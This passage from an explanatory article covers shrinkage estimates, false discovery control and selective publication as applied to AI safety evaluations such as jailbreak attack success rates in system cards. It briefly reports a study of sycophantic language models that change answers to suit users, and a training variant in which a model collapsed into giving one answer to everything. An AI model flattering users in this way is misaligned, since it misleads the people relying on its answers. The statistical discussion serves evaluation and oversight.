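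Senn explains the apparent paradox by asking how much an analyst must know to have a prior at all. In his simulation, even 1,000 true values drawn from a normal prior showed its shape only fairly well. Stating the prior exactly is therefore like having already seen thousands of treatments, each measured in an enormous sample. An analyst who knows that much learns almost nothing more from nine other results in the same experiment.

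If the analyst is unsure of the prior, the other results become informative. In one of Senn's examples, the largest of a group of drug results is 3 and the others average 1. With a fully known prior, the posterior mean for the largest is 2, however many drugs were in the group. Senn then supposes that the drugs belong to a chemical class whose average is unknown. If all drugs in the class are equally active and there are 100 of them, the estimate falls to about 1.0. If half of the prior variance lies between classes and half within them, the estimate is 2 again. If more than half lies within classes, it rises above 2. The data are the same each time, and Senn calls this dependence on the prior disturbing.

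The no-adjustment result also requires each estimate to concern a different true value. Senn contrasts testing ten treatments once each with splitting 200 measurements of a single treatment into ten groups of 20 and reporting only the highest group average. A Bayesian must adjust in the second case because all ten averages estimate the same quantity. A developer who ran one jailbreak test ten times on one model and published only the lowest rate would create the same problem.

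Above all, the prior has to describe the full collection of results. If the developer withheld its worst results, an analyst who estimates m and t² from only the published results will get both wrong, and shrinkage will pull every estimate towards the wrong average.

### Uses in AI evaluation

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used empirical Bayes to estimate the accuracy of language models on narrow topics, for which a benchmark may have only ten or so questions, in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. For each topic, they combined the raw accuracy with a regression prediction based on the model's identity, its confidence in its answers and the text of the topic. Their formula is the normal one with this prediction in place of m, so it moves each estimate towards the prediction for that topic instead of a single average for all topics.

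They tested four small models that were current in 2024. From each large dataset they drew small samples 1,000 times and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full dataset, which they treated as the true value. Across the multiple-choice datasets, shrinkage gave an average squared error 30% lower than raw accuracy and 20% lower than the regression alone. Its 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the usual ones, although on some datasets they contained the true value less than 95% of the time. Shrinkage did worse than the raw scores on the text-generation tasks in the BIG-bench collection, where most topics had many questions, with a squared error of 0.0016 compared with 0.0010.

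The UK AI Security Institute developed a more elaborate version, a hierarchical Bayesian method described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). Questions sit within subjects, subjects within broader domains, and domains within models. Each level has its own prior, centred on the level above. Instead of using single estimates of m and t², as basic empirical Bayes does, HiBayES puts priors on them too, so uncertainty about them widens the final intervals.

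In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, because most are reasoning questions. HiBayES put the overall figure midway between the two domain estimates, with an interval wide enough to span both. A system card that averages jailbreak rates over categories of unequal size has the same problem, since the average depends on how many prompts the developer wrote for each.

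Luettgau and colleagues say that HiBayES needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything in a single model. This is Dawid's argument, so it holds only if the priors are reasonable. The priors in that demonstration look too tight for general use. They imply that two domains will typically differ by a few percentage points, but coding and reasoning differed by 37. The demonstration had thousands of questions, which were enough to override the prior. With ten questions per domain, the method would have pulled the two estimates close together. Luettgau and colleagues do recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model.

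They also recommend treating two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule needs caution because a wide interval may only reflect a small sample. A test with ten attempts could give an interval from 10% to 60%, which would contain almost any precise estimate without showing that the two rates are equal.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), in February 2026. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two estimands that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included. This distinction is also why Anthropic's 40 coding scenarios needed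 two different ranges.

NIST's researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. The mixed models treat the difficulty of each question as a draw from a shared distribution, which serves as a prior. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, this method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower intervals. The added precision depends on further assumptions about the questions, and evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

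In all three projects, the researchers ran the tests themselves and had every result, so their gains in precision do not automatically carry over to results that a developer chose to publish.

### Whether the evaluations are comparable

A shared prior makes sense if, before seeing the results, an analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one test than from another. A system card as a whole does not meet this condition. The Fable 5.1 card, for example, lists a rate of 0.1% for single ready-made attacks and 77.5% for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts. An analyst should not estimate either rate by shrinking it towards the other.

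Pooling unlike tests can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a card has 20 tests of ordinary harmful requests with true rates close to 1%, and five tests of adaptive attacks with true rates around 40%, varying by about five points. One adaptive test gives 30% with a standard error of seven points. This is low for an adaptive test, so shrinking it towards the adaptive average raises it to about 37%. If the analyst pools all 25 tests, the average is 8.8% and shrinkage lowers the same result to about 26%. Hayashi says more generally that the James-Stein method is unsuitable for a mixture of groups with widely separated averages. The theorem still holds, but the reduction in total error is small and some individual estimates become less accurate.

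An analyst can group similar tests, or use a regression as Fogliato and colleagues did. But human judgement may be a poor guide to which tests are similar. When Fogliato and colleagues removed topic information from their regression, precision hardly changed. The model's identity and its confidence mattered much more. NIST found that difficulty labels written by a science benchmark's creators were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

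Grouping also leaves fewer results from which to estimate each prior. Even the ten jailbreak tests in the earlier example are too few to estimate t² precisely. Their variance is 23.1, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying variance runs from about 11 to 77. A result could therefore keep anywhere from 18% to 88% of its distance from the mean, and the estimate for the 17% test could be anywhere from 10.4% to 16.1%. A hierarchical model like HiBayES would include this uncertainty, while the simple calculation gives only a single estimate of 13.9%.

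Results can also cluster at the extremes within a single test. Luettgau and colleagues ran several models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, usually with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, a model either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a beta distribution, fitted these results better than one without that extra variation. Unlike a bell curve, a beta distribution can concentrate near both 0 and 1.

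The Fable 5.1 coding results seem to have a similar shape. A rough fit to the overall rate of 9.26% and the nine scenarios without a success gives a prior of about Beta(0.36, 3.5), which carries only as much weight as four attempts. A scenario with no successes in 200 attempts would have a posterior mean of 0.18%, so there is almost no shrinkage. The scenarios differ so much that results from 39 of them are little help in estimating the rate for the fortieth. The same fit implies a correlation of about 0.2 between attempts at the same scenario, twice the value assumed earlier for illustration. This higher correlation widens the likely range for coding work in general to roughly 5% to 13%.

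Comparability also requires that the tests measure success in the same way, which different judges and scoring rules can prevent.

### When underestimates cost more

The posterior mean is the best estimate when the standard is expected squared error. Robbins defined the goal as minimising the expected squared deviation from the true value, Fogliato and colleagues judged their method by average squared error, and the James-Stein theorem is about total squared error. For two reasons, squared error is a questionable standard for safety.

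Shrinkage can lower the total error across a collection of tests while making the estimate for one unusual test worse, and that test may be the dangerous one. Suppose the true rate for the jailbreak test with a result of 17% is also 17%. If the developer repeated that test many times and applied the same shrinkage, the estimates would average about 13.9%, three points too low. In the 1970s, Efron and Carl Morris proposed a compromise that limits how far shrinkage can move any single estimate. It gives up some of the total improvement to reduce the errors on outliers.

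The second reason is that squared error penalises an overestimate as much as an underestimate of the same size. A developer that overestimates a model's ability to help with a biological weapon may add unnecessary safeguards and refuse legitimate users, while an underestimate could contribute to a catastrophe.

When underestimating a rate is worse than overestimating it, analysts can use a different summary of the posterior distribution. Suppose that each point of underestimation is nine times as bad as each point of overestimation. The best estimate is then the 90th percentile of the posterior, which the true rate has a 10% chance of exceeding. Raising the estimate slightly from there would add a penalty of 1 per point with 90% probability and remove a penalty of 9 per point with 10% probability, so the two effects balance. For the category with 8 successes in 50 attempts, the 90th percentile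 is about 15.5%, just below the raw rate of 16%. For the category with no successes, it is about 4.3%, nearly twice the posterior mean.

An analyst who accepts this objection to the posterior mean as a summary can still use the prior. A safety decision may not need a single estimate. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a policy that treats a model as dangerous if it answers more than 25% of a test correctly. They point out that scores of 24.9% and 25.1% call for much the same level of concern, and recommend decision rules based on probabilities. If the threshold for attack success is 10%, the category with 8 successes has about a 60% chance of exceeding it, and the category with none has about a 0.1% chance. A cautious developer might act when that chance reaches 5%.

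The cost ratio is a judgement that cannot be derived from statistics, and a developer may choose a lower ratio than the people its model puts at risk would. A high ratio also makes the answer depend more on the upper tail of the prior. Few results fall there, so the collection gives the least information about the values that matter most for safety.

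## False discovery rates and what counts as a discovery

Shrinkage improves estimates, but readers of a system card often want a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a new model is easier to jailbreak than the last one. When a card reports many tests, some of these answers will be wrong by chance. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among the results an analyst declares to be findings. If the analyst declares R findings and V of them are false, the false discovery rate is the average of V/R over many repetitions of the tests and analysis, counting V/R as zero when R is zero.

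The usual rule of declaring a finding whenever p is below 0.05 does not control the share of findings that are false. Suppose an analyst runs 1,000 tests, and the null hypothesis is true in 900 of them. About 45 of the 900 will reach p < 0.05 by chance. If the tests also detect 80 of the 100 real effects, the analyst has about 125 findings, and about 36% of them are false.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

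In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that keeps the false discovery rate at or below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest p-value with kq/m, for every k.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below kq/m.
4. Declare the tests with the k smallest p-values to be findings.

For example, suppose q is 0.05 and ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.016, 0.019, 0.024, 0.041, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. The thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. The fifth p-value, 0.024, is below its threshold of 0.025, and no later one passes, so the analyst declares five findings. These include the third result, even though 0.016 is above its threshold of 0.015. The usual rule of p < 0.05 would give six findings. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with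 q/m to limit the chance of even one false finding, would give two.

The procedure works because p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 when the null hypothesis is true. A cut-off of t therefore lets in at most about mt false findings. If k results fall at or below the cut-off, the share of them that are false is at most about mt/k. The procedure uses the largest cut-off that keeps this figure at or below q.

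Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small open models to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to change an answer to suit the user's apparent beliefs. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 166 of their tests, and 77 remained significant at q = 0.05. All 77 had p-values of 0.0228 or less, just under the threshold of 77 × 0.05/166 = 0.0232. If 5% of these findings are false, about four are, but the procedure cannot identify which.

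The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain technical sense. Mytsyk and colleagues think positive dependence is plausible because tests within a training run share questions and a starting model.

The paper also limited what it could discover by testing only for improvement. With one version of the training reward, the share of answers that changed under user pressure rose by 24 percentage points and accuracy under pressure fell by 29 points, but neither change could count as a discovery. With a different prompt, the same model showed a significant fall in sycophancy because it had collapsed into giving the same answer to everything, so user pressure no longer changed its answers. The paper flags this result, which is a true discovery in the statistical sense but worthless as evidence of honesty.

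### The chance that a particular finding is false

A reader may care less about the false share of 77 findings than about one of them. The two-groups model, which Bradley Efron and Robert Tibshirani introduced in 2002, addresses this. It supposes that a fraction π₀ of tests have a true null hypothesis and that the rest have real effects. If f₀ and f₁ describe how common each z-score is in the two groups, the curve for the whole collection is

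f(z) = π₀f₀(z) + (1 − π₀)f₁(z)

The local false discovery rate is the share of this curve's height at z that comes from true nulls, π₀f₀(z)/f(z). By Bayes' rule, this is the posterior probability that a result at z is a true null, where the prior now puts probability π₀ on exactly the null value. As with Tweedie's formula, an analyst can estimate f from a histogram of all the results.

Suppose 90% of null hypotheses are true and real effects have z-scores centred on 3. About 20% of results with a z-score above 2 are then false, but a result of exactly 2 has a 67% chance of being false. The share for the whole group is lower because the group includes much stronger results. Raising the cut-off to 2.7 reduces that share to about 5%, but a result at the cut-off still has a 20% chance of being false.

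The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the expected share of false discoveries among all the findings it reports, keeping it at or below a chosen level q. It is close to an empirical Bayes method that estimates the overall distribution of results from the observed ones and cautiously sets π₀, the proportion of tested effects that are truly null, to 1. Because q applies to the findings as a group, the weakest of them are less reliable than q suggests.

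With a single test, the procedure reduces to comparing p with q, so a result of p = 0.047 would be a discovery at q = 0.05. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, estimated that under reasonable assumptions the null hypothesis is true in at least 26% of such cases. He called this figure a false discovery rate too, but conceded that using the same name might have been a mistake.

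### When only significant results are published

To apply the procedure, an analyst must know how many tests were run. If a developer runs 100 tests and every null hypothesis is true, about five will reach p < 0.05. An analyst with all 100 results would compare the smallest p-value with 0.0005, the next with 0.0010 and so on, and declare no findings about 95% of the time.

Now suppose the developer publishes only the five. The analyst sets m to 5, so the threshold for the largest p-value is 5 × 0.05/5 = 0.05. Every published p-value is below 0.05, so the procedure accepts all five. All five are false, so the false discovery rate is 100%, although the analyst followed the procedure correctly and chose a limit of 5%. With this limit, the procedure accepts every result in any collection that contains only results with p < 0.05.

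One fix is to divide each published p-value by 0.05 before applying the procedure. If the null hypothesis is true, published p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so dividing by 0.05 spreads them evenly between 0 and 1 again. Published p-values of 0.004, 0.013, 0.022, 0.034 and 0.047 become 0.08, 0.26, 0.44, 0.68 and 0.94, and the procedure accepts none of them. It would have accepted the smallest alone only if that p-value had been 0.0005 or less before the division, the same threshold as when the procedure is applied to all 100 results.

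*Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* (Hung and Fithian, 2019) explains that this repair assumes all results with p below the cut-off are equally likely to be published, whatever their exact p-values. Some significant results may go unpublished, provided that strong ones are as likely to be missing as weak ones. The paper also shows that the repair works for claims about direction. If the true effect is in the opposite direction to the claim, the adjusted p-values tend to be larger than they would be if spread evenly, so the method errs on the side of caution.

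They applied the idea to a large project that repeated 100 psychology experiments. They estimated the number of false findings among the 68 original studies with a suitable significant result by doubling the number of p-values between 0.025 and 0.05, since half of the false findings should fall there. By this estimate, 32% of the claims had the wrong direction or a negligible effect. For studies with p < 0.005, the estimate was 7%, with an upper bound of 18%.

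The assumption fails if researchers run several analyses and publish only the best. When the null hypothesis is true and a researcher reports the smallest of 20 independent p-values, about 15% of the reported values below 0.05 are also below 0.005, compared with 10% under an even spread. The repair then accepts too many false findings. A developer could break the assumption in the other direction by reporting slight declines in safety and withholding severe ones. The strongest evidence would then be missing, and rescaling the published p-values could not recover it.

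Disclosing the number of tests would be a better remedy. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure never counts a result with a p-value above q as a discovery, so the exact values of those larger p-values don't affect its output. If a developer published every result with p < 0.05 and the total number of tests, outsiders could run the procedure at q = 0.05 and get the same discoveries as if they had every p-value. Statisticians call this censoring; it would be truncation if the number of missing results were unknown.

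Knowing how many tests were run can make a large difference to which results a reader can accept. Suppose that Mytsyk and colleagues had published only results with p-values below 0.0232, without saying how many tests they ran. A reader would have to divide each p-value by 0.0232, and could not accept any result with an original p-value above about 0.0012. Readers can accept results up to 0.0228 because they know that there were 89 other tests.

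### The dispute over medical research

The best-known attempt to estimate a false discovery rate from published results alone comes from medicine. In an earlier paper, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) had argued from assumptions about how researchers choose and test hypotheses. For example, if 1% of tested hypotheses are true and studies detect 80% of the true ones, then 86% of results significant at the 5% level are false.

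Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek tried to measure the rate instead. Their program collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of 77,430 papers in five leading medical journals. They modelled the values below 0.05 as a mixture of an even spread for false findings and a curve concentrated near zero for true ones. The weight on the even spread, which is the estimated false discovery rate, was 14%, with a standard deviation of 1%. They published the result as *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate* (Jager and Leek, 2013) in the January 2014 issue of *Biostatistics*. Their preprint had a bolder title, *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*.

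The journal published several critical responses alongside the article. Card and Srivastava (2014), in *Summary and discussion of "Why Most Published Research Findings Are False"*, collect the main objections:

- Abstracts contain the most impressive results. In a small sample, Benjamini and Yotam Hechtlinger found that a typical paper had about 24 p-values in its text and two in its abstract, and that the abstract had the best one 76% of the time.
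- The analysis seemed to leave out many values reported as exactly 0.05 or "p < 0.05". Including them would raise the estimate to about 21%.
- Biased studies do not produce evenly spread p-values when there is no effect. Martijn Schuemie and colleagues tried the method on observational studies of effects known to be absent, and it greatly underestimated the false discovery rate.
- About half of the studies were randomised trials or systematic reviews, which are more reliable than most medical research.

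Jager and Leek tested the first problem in a simulation where researchers reported only the smallest of 20 p-values. The method underestimated the false discovery rate, though by less when the true rate was low. Leek had made the same point in an earlier reply to the statistician Andrew Gelman, *Why I disagree with Andrew Gelman's critique of my paper* (Leek, 2013), where he also complained that Gelman assumed widespread manipulation of p-values without data on how common it was in medicine. This defence of the 14% estimate is partly circular because it assumes that the true rate is low. A method that underestimates high rates could also produce 14% when the true rate is higher.

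In their formal reply to the journal's critics, Jager and Leek welcomed the additional data several of them had collected. Leek still thought it unlikely that most published research was false, but acknowledged in *Is most science false?* (Leek, 2013) that the answer probably depends on the field, the journal and the definition of "false".

Later work supports a figure well below 50% for leading medical journals. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, estimated an upper limit instead of the rate itself. If studies detected every real effect, all the non-significant results would come from true nulls. The false share would then be as large as it could be for a given discovery rate D, the proportion of all tests that are significant:

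maximum false discovery rate = [(1 − D)/D] × [0.05/0.95]

A discovery rate of 30% gives a maximum false discovery rate of 12%. Because journals favour significant results, Schimmack and Bartoš estimated the discovery rate, D, with a model of the significant z-scores. They used only clinical trials and took one p-value from each abstract. Their maximum false discovery rate was 13% (95% interval 8% to 21%). Jager and Leek's method gave 19% on the same data. In simulations without manipulated p-values, that method tended to overestimate the false discovery rate, so its errors can go in either direction. In *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area*, Hall and Hendricks (2020) extended the method to 94 journals and found average rates of 26% for cancer journals and 19% for general medicine.

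These estimates share an assumption, so they don't independently confirm one another. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, point out that the methods of Jager and Leek, Hung and Fithian, and apparently Schimmack and Bartoš all require the probability of publication to be constant above the significance cut-off. If authors usually put their best result in the abstract, all these estimates could be too low. The original standard deviation of 1% covered only chance error, not this possible bias.

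Gelman's deeper objection was to classifying findings as true or false at all. In *Let's stop talking about published research findings being true or false* (2017), he argued that statistical claims are only loosely linked to scientific hypotheses. Leek considered the issue mostly semantic, noting that if no effect is ever exactly zero, every published finding is true by Ioannidis's own standard. The objection matters more for AI safety, because nobody expects two models to have exactly the same attack success rate. With enough attack attempts, almost any difference would count as a "discovery", even one too small to matter.

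### What a system card could discover

System cards mostly report rates, which are neither true nor false on their own, so a reader has to turn them into claims with null hypotheses before applying false discovery control. The asterisks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant card mark one kind of claim, that a score has changed since the previous model. For a release decision, knowing which side of a danger threshold the true rate is on is more useful. This also avoids the problem of exact nulls, because the side it is on matters even if no rate exactly equals the threshold.

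Suppose a developer considers an attack success rate above 10% in any category dangerous. By analogy with medicine, the null hypothesis would be that the rate is 10% or lower, and the discovery would be that it is higher. A false discovery is then a false alarm. Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% means that on average no more than 5% of the alarms are false, but it doesn't limit how many dangers the developer misses, since a developer that never raised an alarm would have a false discovery rate of zero.

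Small tests are likely to miss dangers. With 50 independent attempts, the developer needs at least ten successes to conclude at the 5% level that the rate is above 10%. If the true rate is 15%, the test will produce fewer than ten about 79% of the time. The developer could then truthfully report no significant evidence of danger. Running fewer attempts would make this result even easier to get.

If missing a danger is the more serious error, the analyst should reverse the null hypothesis. The null is then that the rate is 10% or higher, and a discovery is a finding that it is below 10%. A false discovery is a dangerous category that the developer has declared safe, so controlling the false discovery rate limits the more serious error.

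To test the reversed null, the analyst calculates how likely a result this low would be if the true rate were exactly 10%, the value at which a dangerous model is most likely to look safe. With two successes in 50 attempts, the observed rate is 4%, and the probability of two or fewer successes is

0.9⁵⁰ + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁹ + 1,225 × 0.1² × 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.11

This is above 0.05, so the developer can't claim to be below the threshold, even though the observed rate is less than half of it. The table gives the p-values for both claims.

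| Successes in 50 attempts | Observed rate | p-value for "above 10%" | p-value for "below 10%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.995 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 4% | 0.966 | 0.112 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.569 | 0.616 |
| 9 | 18% | 0.058 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.025 | 0.991 |

A result of two to nine successes supports neither claim. A developer that treats "not shown to be dangerous" as "safe" would still clear the model, but one that requires evidence of safety would not. OpenAI came close to the second policy when it classified GPT-5 as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

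More attempts can provide enough evidence. Eight successes in 200 attempts is also a rate of 4%, but the p-value for "below 10%" is about 0.0014. Lower thresholds require more attempts. To show at the 5% level that a rate is below 1%, a developer needs at least 299 attempts without a success, so the 200 failed attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 would not be enough.

All these calculations treat the attempts as independent. Suppose instead that the 200 attempts were 50 at each of four scenarios, and that attempts at the same scenario had a correlation of 0.2, as a rough fit to the Fable 5.1 results suggested. They would then carry about as much information as 19 independent attempts. The p-value for "below 10%" would rise from 0.0014 to roughly 0.2, so ignoring the correlation would make an unproven claim of safety look well established.

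Reversing the null also changes the effect of an omission. Under the usual null, a missing test gives no sign of danger, so leaving it out helps the developer. If the null is reversed, the missing category is still presumed dangerous because the developer hasn't shown that it is safe. This works only if someone has listed the required categories in advance, since readers otherwise can't tell that one is missing.

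### Many claims of safety at once

When a card covers many categories, an analyst can apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the reversed p-values, so that on average at most 5% of the categories declared safe are dangerous. That limit may be too lenient, because an attacker needs only one dangerous category and a card that declared 100 categories safe could include five.

A developer could also weaken the standard by adding easy tests. Suppose a card has ten categories, one with a reversed p-value of 0.04 and the rest above 0.3. The first category would need a p-value of 0.005 or less to be declared safe, so it fails. The developer then adds 90 old tests that every recent model passes, with p-values close to zero. The 0.04 is now the 91st smallest of 100 p-values, so its threshold rises to 91 × 0.05/100 = 0.0455 and the procedure declares the category safe, although the evidence about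 it hasn't changed. The guarantee on the false discovery rate still holds, because one error would be a small share of 91 findings. Retiring saturated tests would prevent this, though it can look like concealment.

The Bonferroni correction is better suited to severe dangers because it limits the chance of declaring even one dangerous category safe. Its threshold is 0.005 for ten categories and 0.0005 for 100, so padding the card with extra categories makes each claim of safety harder to establish. But some safe categories will fail unless the developer runs much larger tests.

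Both corrections fail if selective publication leaves only passed tests on the card. The earlier repair works here too, but because successful attacks come in whole numbers, the analyst should divide each p-value by the exact chance that a model at the threshold would pass. In a test with 200 attempts, a model passes at the 5% level if 12 or fewer attacks succeed, which would happen 3.2% of the time for a model with a true rate of 10%. The p-value for eight successes becomes 0.0014/0.032, or about 0.043, so that result, taken alone, still supports a claim of safety. In a test with 50 attempts, a model passes if at most one attack succeeds, and the adjusted p-value for no successes is 0.0052/0.034, or about 0.15. Even that result does not show that the true rate is below 10% if readers would have seen the test only because the model passed it.

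## Shrinkage when only selected results are seen

When a developer withholds some results, an analyst has to infer the prior for the full collection from the published ones. Chen and colleagues worked out how to do this for medical research, where most published results are statistically significant. The inference depends on how results were selected for publication, because different sets of tests can lead to the same published results if the selection differs.

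### Dropping a failed test or repeating it

In an invented example, a developer tests many categories of forbidden request with 50 attacks each. It publishes a category's result only if the model passes, with at most one attack succeeding. Half of the categories have a true attack success rate of 2%, and the other half have a dangerous rate of 10%. The model passes 74% of the tests in the 2% categories and 3.4% in the dangerous ones.

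Suppose the developer tests each category once and publishes only the passes. Few dangerous categories pass, so they make up only 0.034/(0.736 + 0.034), or 4.4%, of the card. Suppose instead that the developer repeats each failed test, without changing the model, until the model passes. A dangerous category needs about 30 runs on average, but every category eventually gets into the card. Readers again see only passes, but half of them are for dangerous categories.

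Chen and colleagues describe the same two habits among scientists. In the first, which they call end truncation, a team runs one experiment per hypothesis, publishes the result if it is significant, and otherwise moves on to a new hypothesis. In the second, which they call per-unit truncation, a team repeats the same experiment until the result is significant.

Let g(μ) be the prior, φ(z − μ) the height at z of a bell curve with variance 1 centred on μ, and P(μ) the chance that a single test with true value μ gives a publishable result. Within the publishable range, the curve describing how common each published result is will be

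one attempt: f(z) = ∫ φ(z − μ) g(μ) dμ / ∫ P(μ) g(μ) dμ

repetition: f(z) = ∫ [φ(z − μ) / P(μ)] g(μ) dμ

The one-attempt formula rescales the publishable part of the curve for all results so that its area is 1. The repetition formula does this separately for each true value's curve, so a true value that rarely gives a publishable result still contributes its full prior weight.

A reweighted prior links the two. It multiplies the prior at each true value by that value's chance of selection, then rescales:

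g*(μ) = P(μ) g(μ) / ∫ P(μ) g(μ) dμ

Replacing g with g* in the repetition formula cancels P(μ) and leaves the one-attempt formula. In the jailbreak example, the reweighting lowers the prior share of dangerous categories from 50% to 4.4%. Chen and colleagues use this link in their calculations because the existing method for putting confidence intervals around empirical Bayes estimates requires a formula that is a simple average over the prior. The repetition formula has this form, but the one-attempt formula also has the prior in its denominator. They therefore calculate with the reweighted prior, then divide by P(μ) to convert back.

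Because of this link, readers also cannot tell from published results which habit produced them. A developer that tested each category once, with half of them dangerous, would publish the same mixture of results as a developer that repeated its failed tests on a set with 4.4% dangerous. In both cases, a reader would be right to think that 4.4% of the published categories are dangerous. But the developer that tested once has left out 61% of its categories, nearly four-fifths of them dangerous, while the other has left out none.

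### How selection distorts the prior

Suppose true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, every result has a standard error of 1, and researchers publish a result only if it is at least 2.1 away from zero. About 14% of results qualify. The full set of results has a variance of 2, half of it from chance, so each result should be shrunk halfway to zero. A published 2.4 becomes 1.2. As Dawid's argument implies, selection does not change this estimate if the analyst knows the prior and each true value was measured only once.

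An analyst who sees only the published results will find a mean of zero and a variance of about 7.7. Subtracting the error variance of 1 gives a prior variance of 6.7. With that prior, each result keeps 6.7/7.7, or 87%, of its distance from zero, so the result of 2.4 shrinks only to about 2.1. The estimate falls by 0.3 when it should fall by 1.2, so three-quarters of the exaggeration remains.

The fitted variance is too large for two reasons. Large true values are more likely to give publishable results, so the true values in published results have a variance of about 2.4 instead of 1. Results are also more likely to be published when the chance error has the same sign as the true value. The errors in published results also have a variance of about 2.4 and are correlated with the true values, so subtracting 1 for error removes much too little.

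The analyst can avoid the mistake by fitting only the part of the bell curve beyond 2.1, where results are visible. If all the results together had a variance of 7.7, those beyond 2.1 would have a variance of about 15.5, twice the observed 7.7. A bell curve with variance 2 matches the observed variance beyond 2.1. Subtracting the variance of 1 due to chance gives the true prior variance of 1.

Tweedie's formula gives the same answer for a prior of any shape. Selection removes the middle of f, the curve for all results, and multiplies the rest by a constant. Multiplying by a constant does not change the slope of log f. At 2.4 the slope is −1.2, so the estimate is again 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. With enough published results close to 2.4, the analyst could measure that slope directly, without knowing anything about the results below 2.1.

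If researchers had repeated each experiment until it gave a publishable result, with the same prior, the right estimate for a result of 2.4 would be about 0.67. A large result is weaker evidence of a large true value when even a true value of zero would eventually have produced one. The choice of formula matters when an analyst takes the prior from outside knowledge. If the analyst instead estimates the prior from the published results, with no restriction on its shape, both formulas give the same estimates because the reweighting cancels out, and the choice affects only conclusions about the missing tests.

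### When developers publish only the low rates

The medical example leads to too little shrinkage because selection kept the extreme results at both ends. A developer that wants to look safe would keep only the results at one end, which can lead to too much shrinkage.

Suppose the true attack success rates of a large set of tests average 15%, with a standard deviation of four points. Each test estimates its rate with a standard error of three points, which takes about 140 attempts. The observed rates then have a standard deviation of five points, and each should be shrunk toward 15%, keeping 16/25, or 64%, of its distance. The developer publishes only the tests with observed rates of 15% or less, which is half of them.

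The published rates average 11.0% and have a variance of about 9.1. Since chance alone would give a variance of 9, an analyst would conclude that the true rates hardly differ and would shrink every test to about 11%. For a test with an observed rate of 15%, the right estimate is 15%, so shrinkage understates the risk by four percentage points. For a test at 7%, the right estimate is 9.9%, so 11% is slightly too high.

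| Observed rate | Correct estimate | Estimate from published tests only |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| 11% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| 7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The analyst's average of 11% is also too low. The true rates average about 12.4% for the published tests and about 17.6% for the unpublished ones. The 11% figure still looks more trustworthy than the raw results, because the calculation seems to have removed the noise.

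If an analyst knew that the cut-off was 15% and that the full curve was bell-shaped, they could work out the average of 15% from the shape of the visible half. Developers don't announce such cut-offs, and the highest published rate only roughly indicates where one might be.

### The MEDLINE analysis

Chen and colleagues applied their method to MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers. They used abstracts from 2000 to 2018 that gave a 95% confidence interval for a ratio, such as the ratio of infection rates in two groups. From each abstract they took one interval, at random if there were several, and converted it to a z-score. This gave 326,060 z-scores. Here μ is a study's true effect divided by its standard error, so it measures the size of the effect relative to the noise.

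The histogram of these z-scores has a deep gap between −1.96 and 1.96, where results are not significant. Chen and colleagues discarded every z-score with an absolute value below 2.1, leaving 247,447. They chose 2.1 instead of 1.96 because some researchers adjust an analysis until its result just crosses the significance threshold, which would distort the numbers immediately above it. A stricter cut-off of 2.24 led to similar conclusions.

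They also ignored the signs. A positive number can mean better survival in one abstract and higher mortality in another, and researchers comparing two treatments can choose which to subtract from the other. The method therefore estimates only the distribution of the absolute value of μ.

The example is a 2019 trial of a treatment to clear the antibiotic-resistant bacterium MRSA from patients leaving hospital. The treated group's hazard of infection was 0.70 times the other group's, with a z-score of −2.22. The table gives 95% intervals for three quantities under three assumptions about the shape of the prior, from the most restrictive to the least.

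| Assumed prior for μ | Shrunken z-score | Chance that an exact repeat is significant in the same direction | Chance that the true effect has the reported sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend of bell curves centred on zero | −1.44 to −1.37 | 31.6% to 32.9% | 93.9% to 96.1% |
| Any curve with a single peak at zero | −1.49 to −1.39 | 30.8% to 33.4% | 90.7% to 97.5% |
| Any smooth curve | −1.67 to −1.10 | 29.7% to 35.0% | 85.1% to 99.9% |

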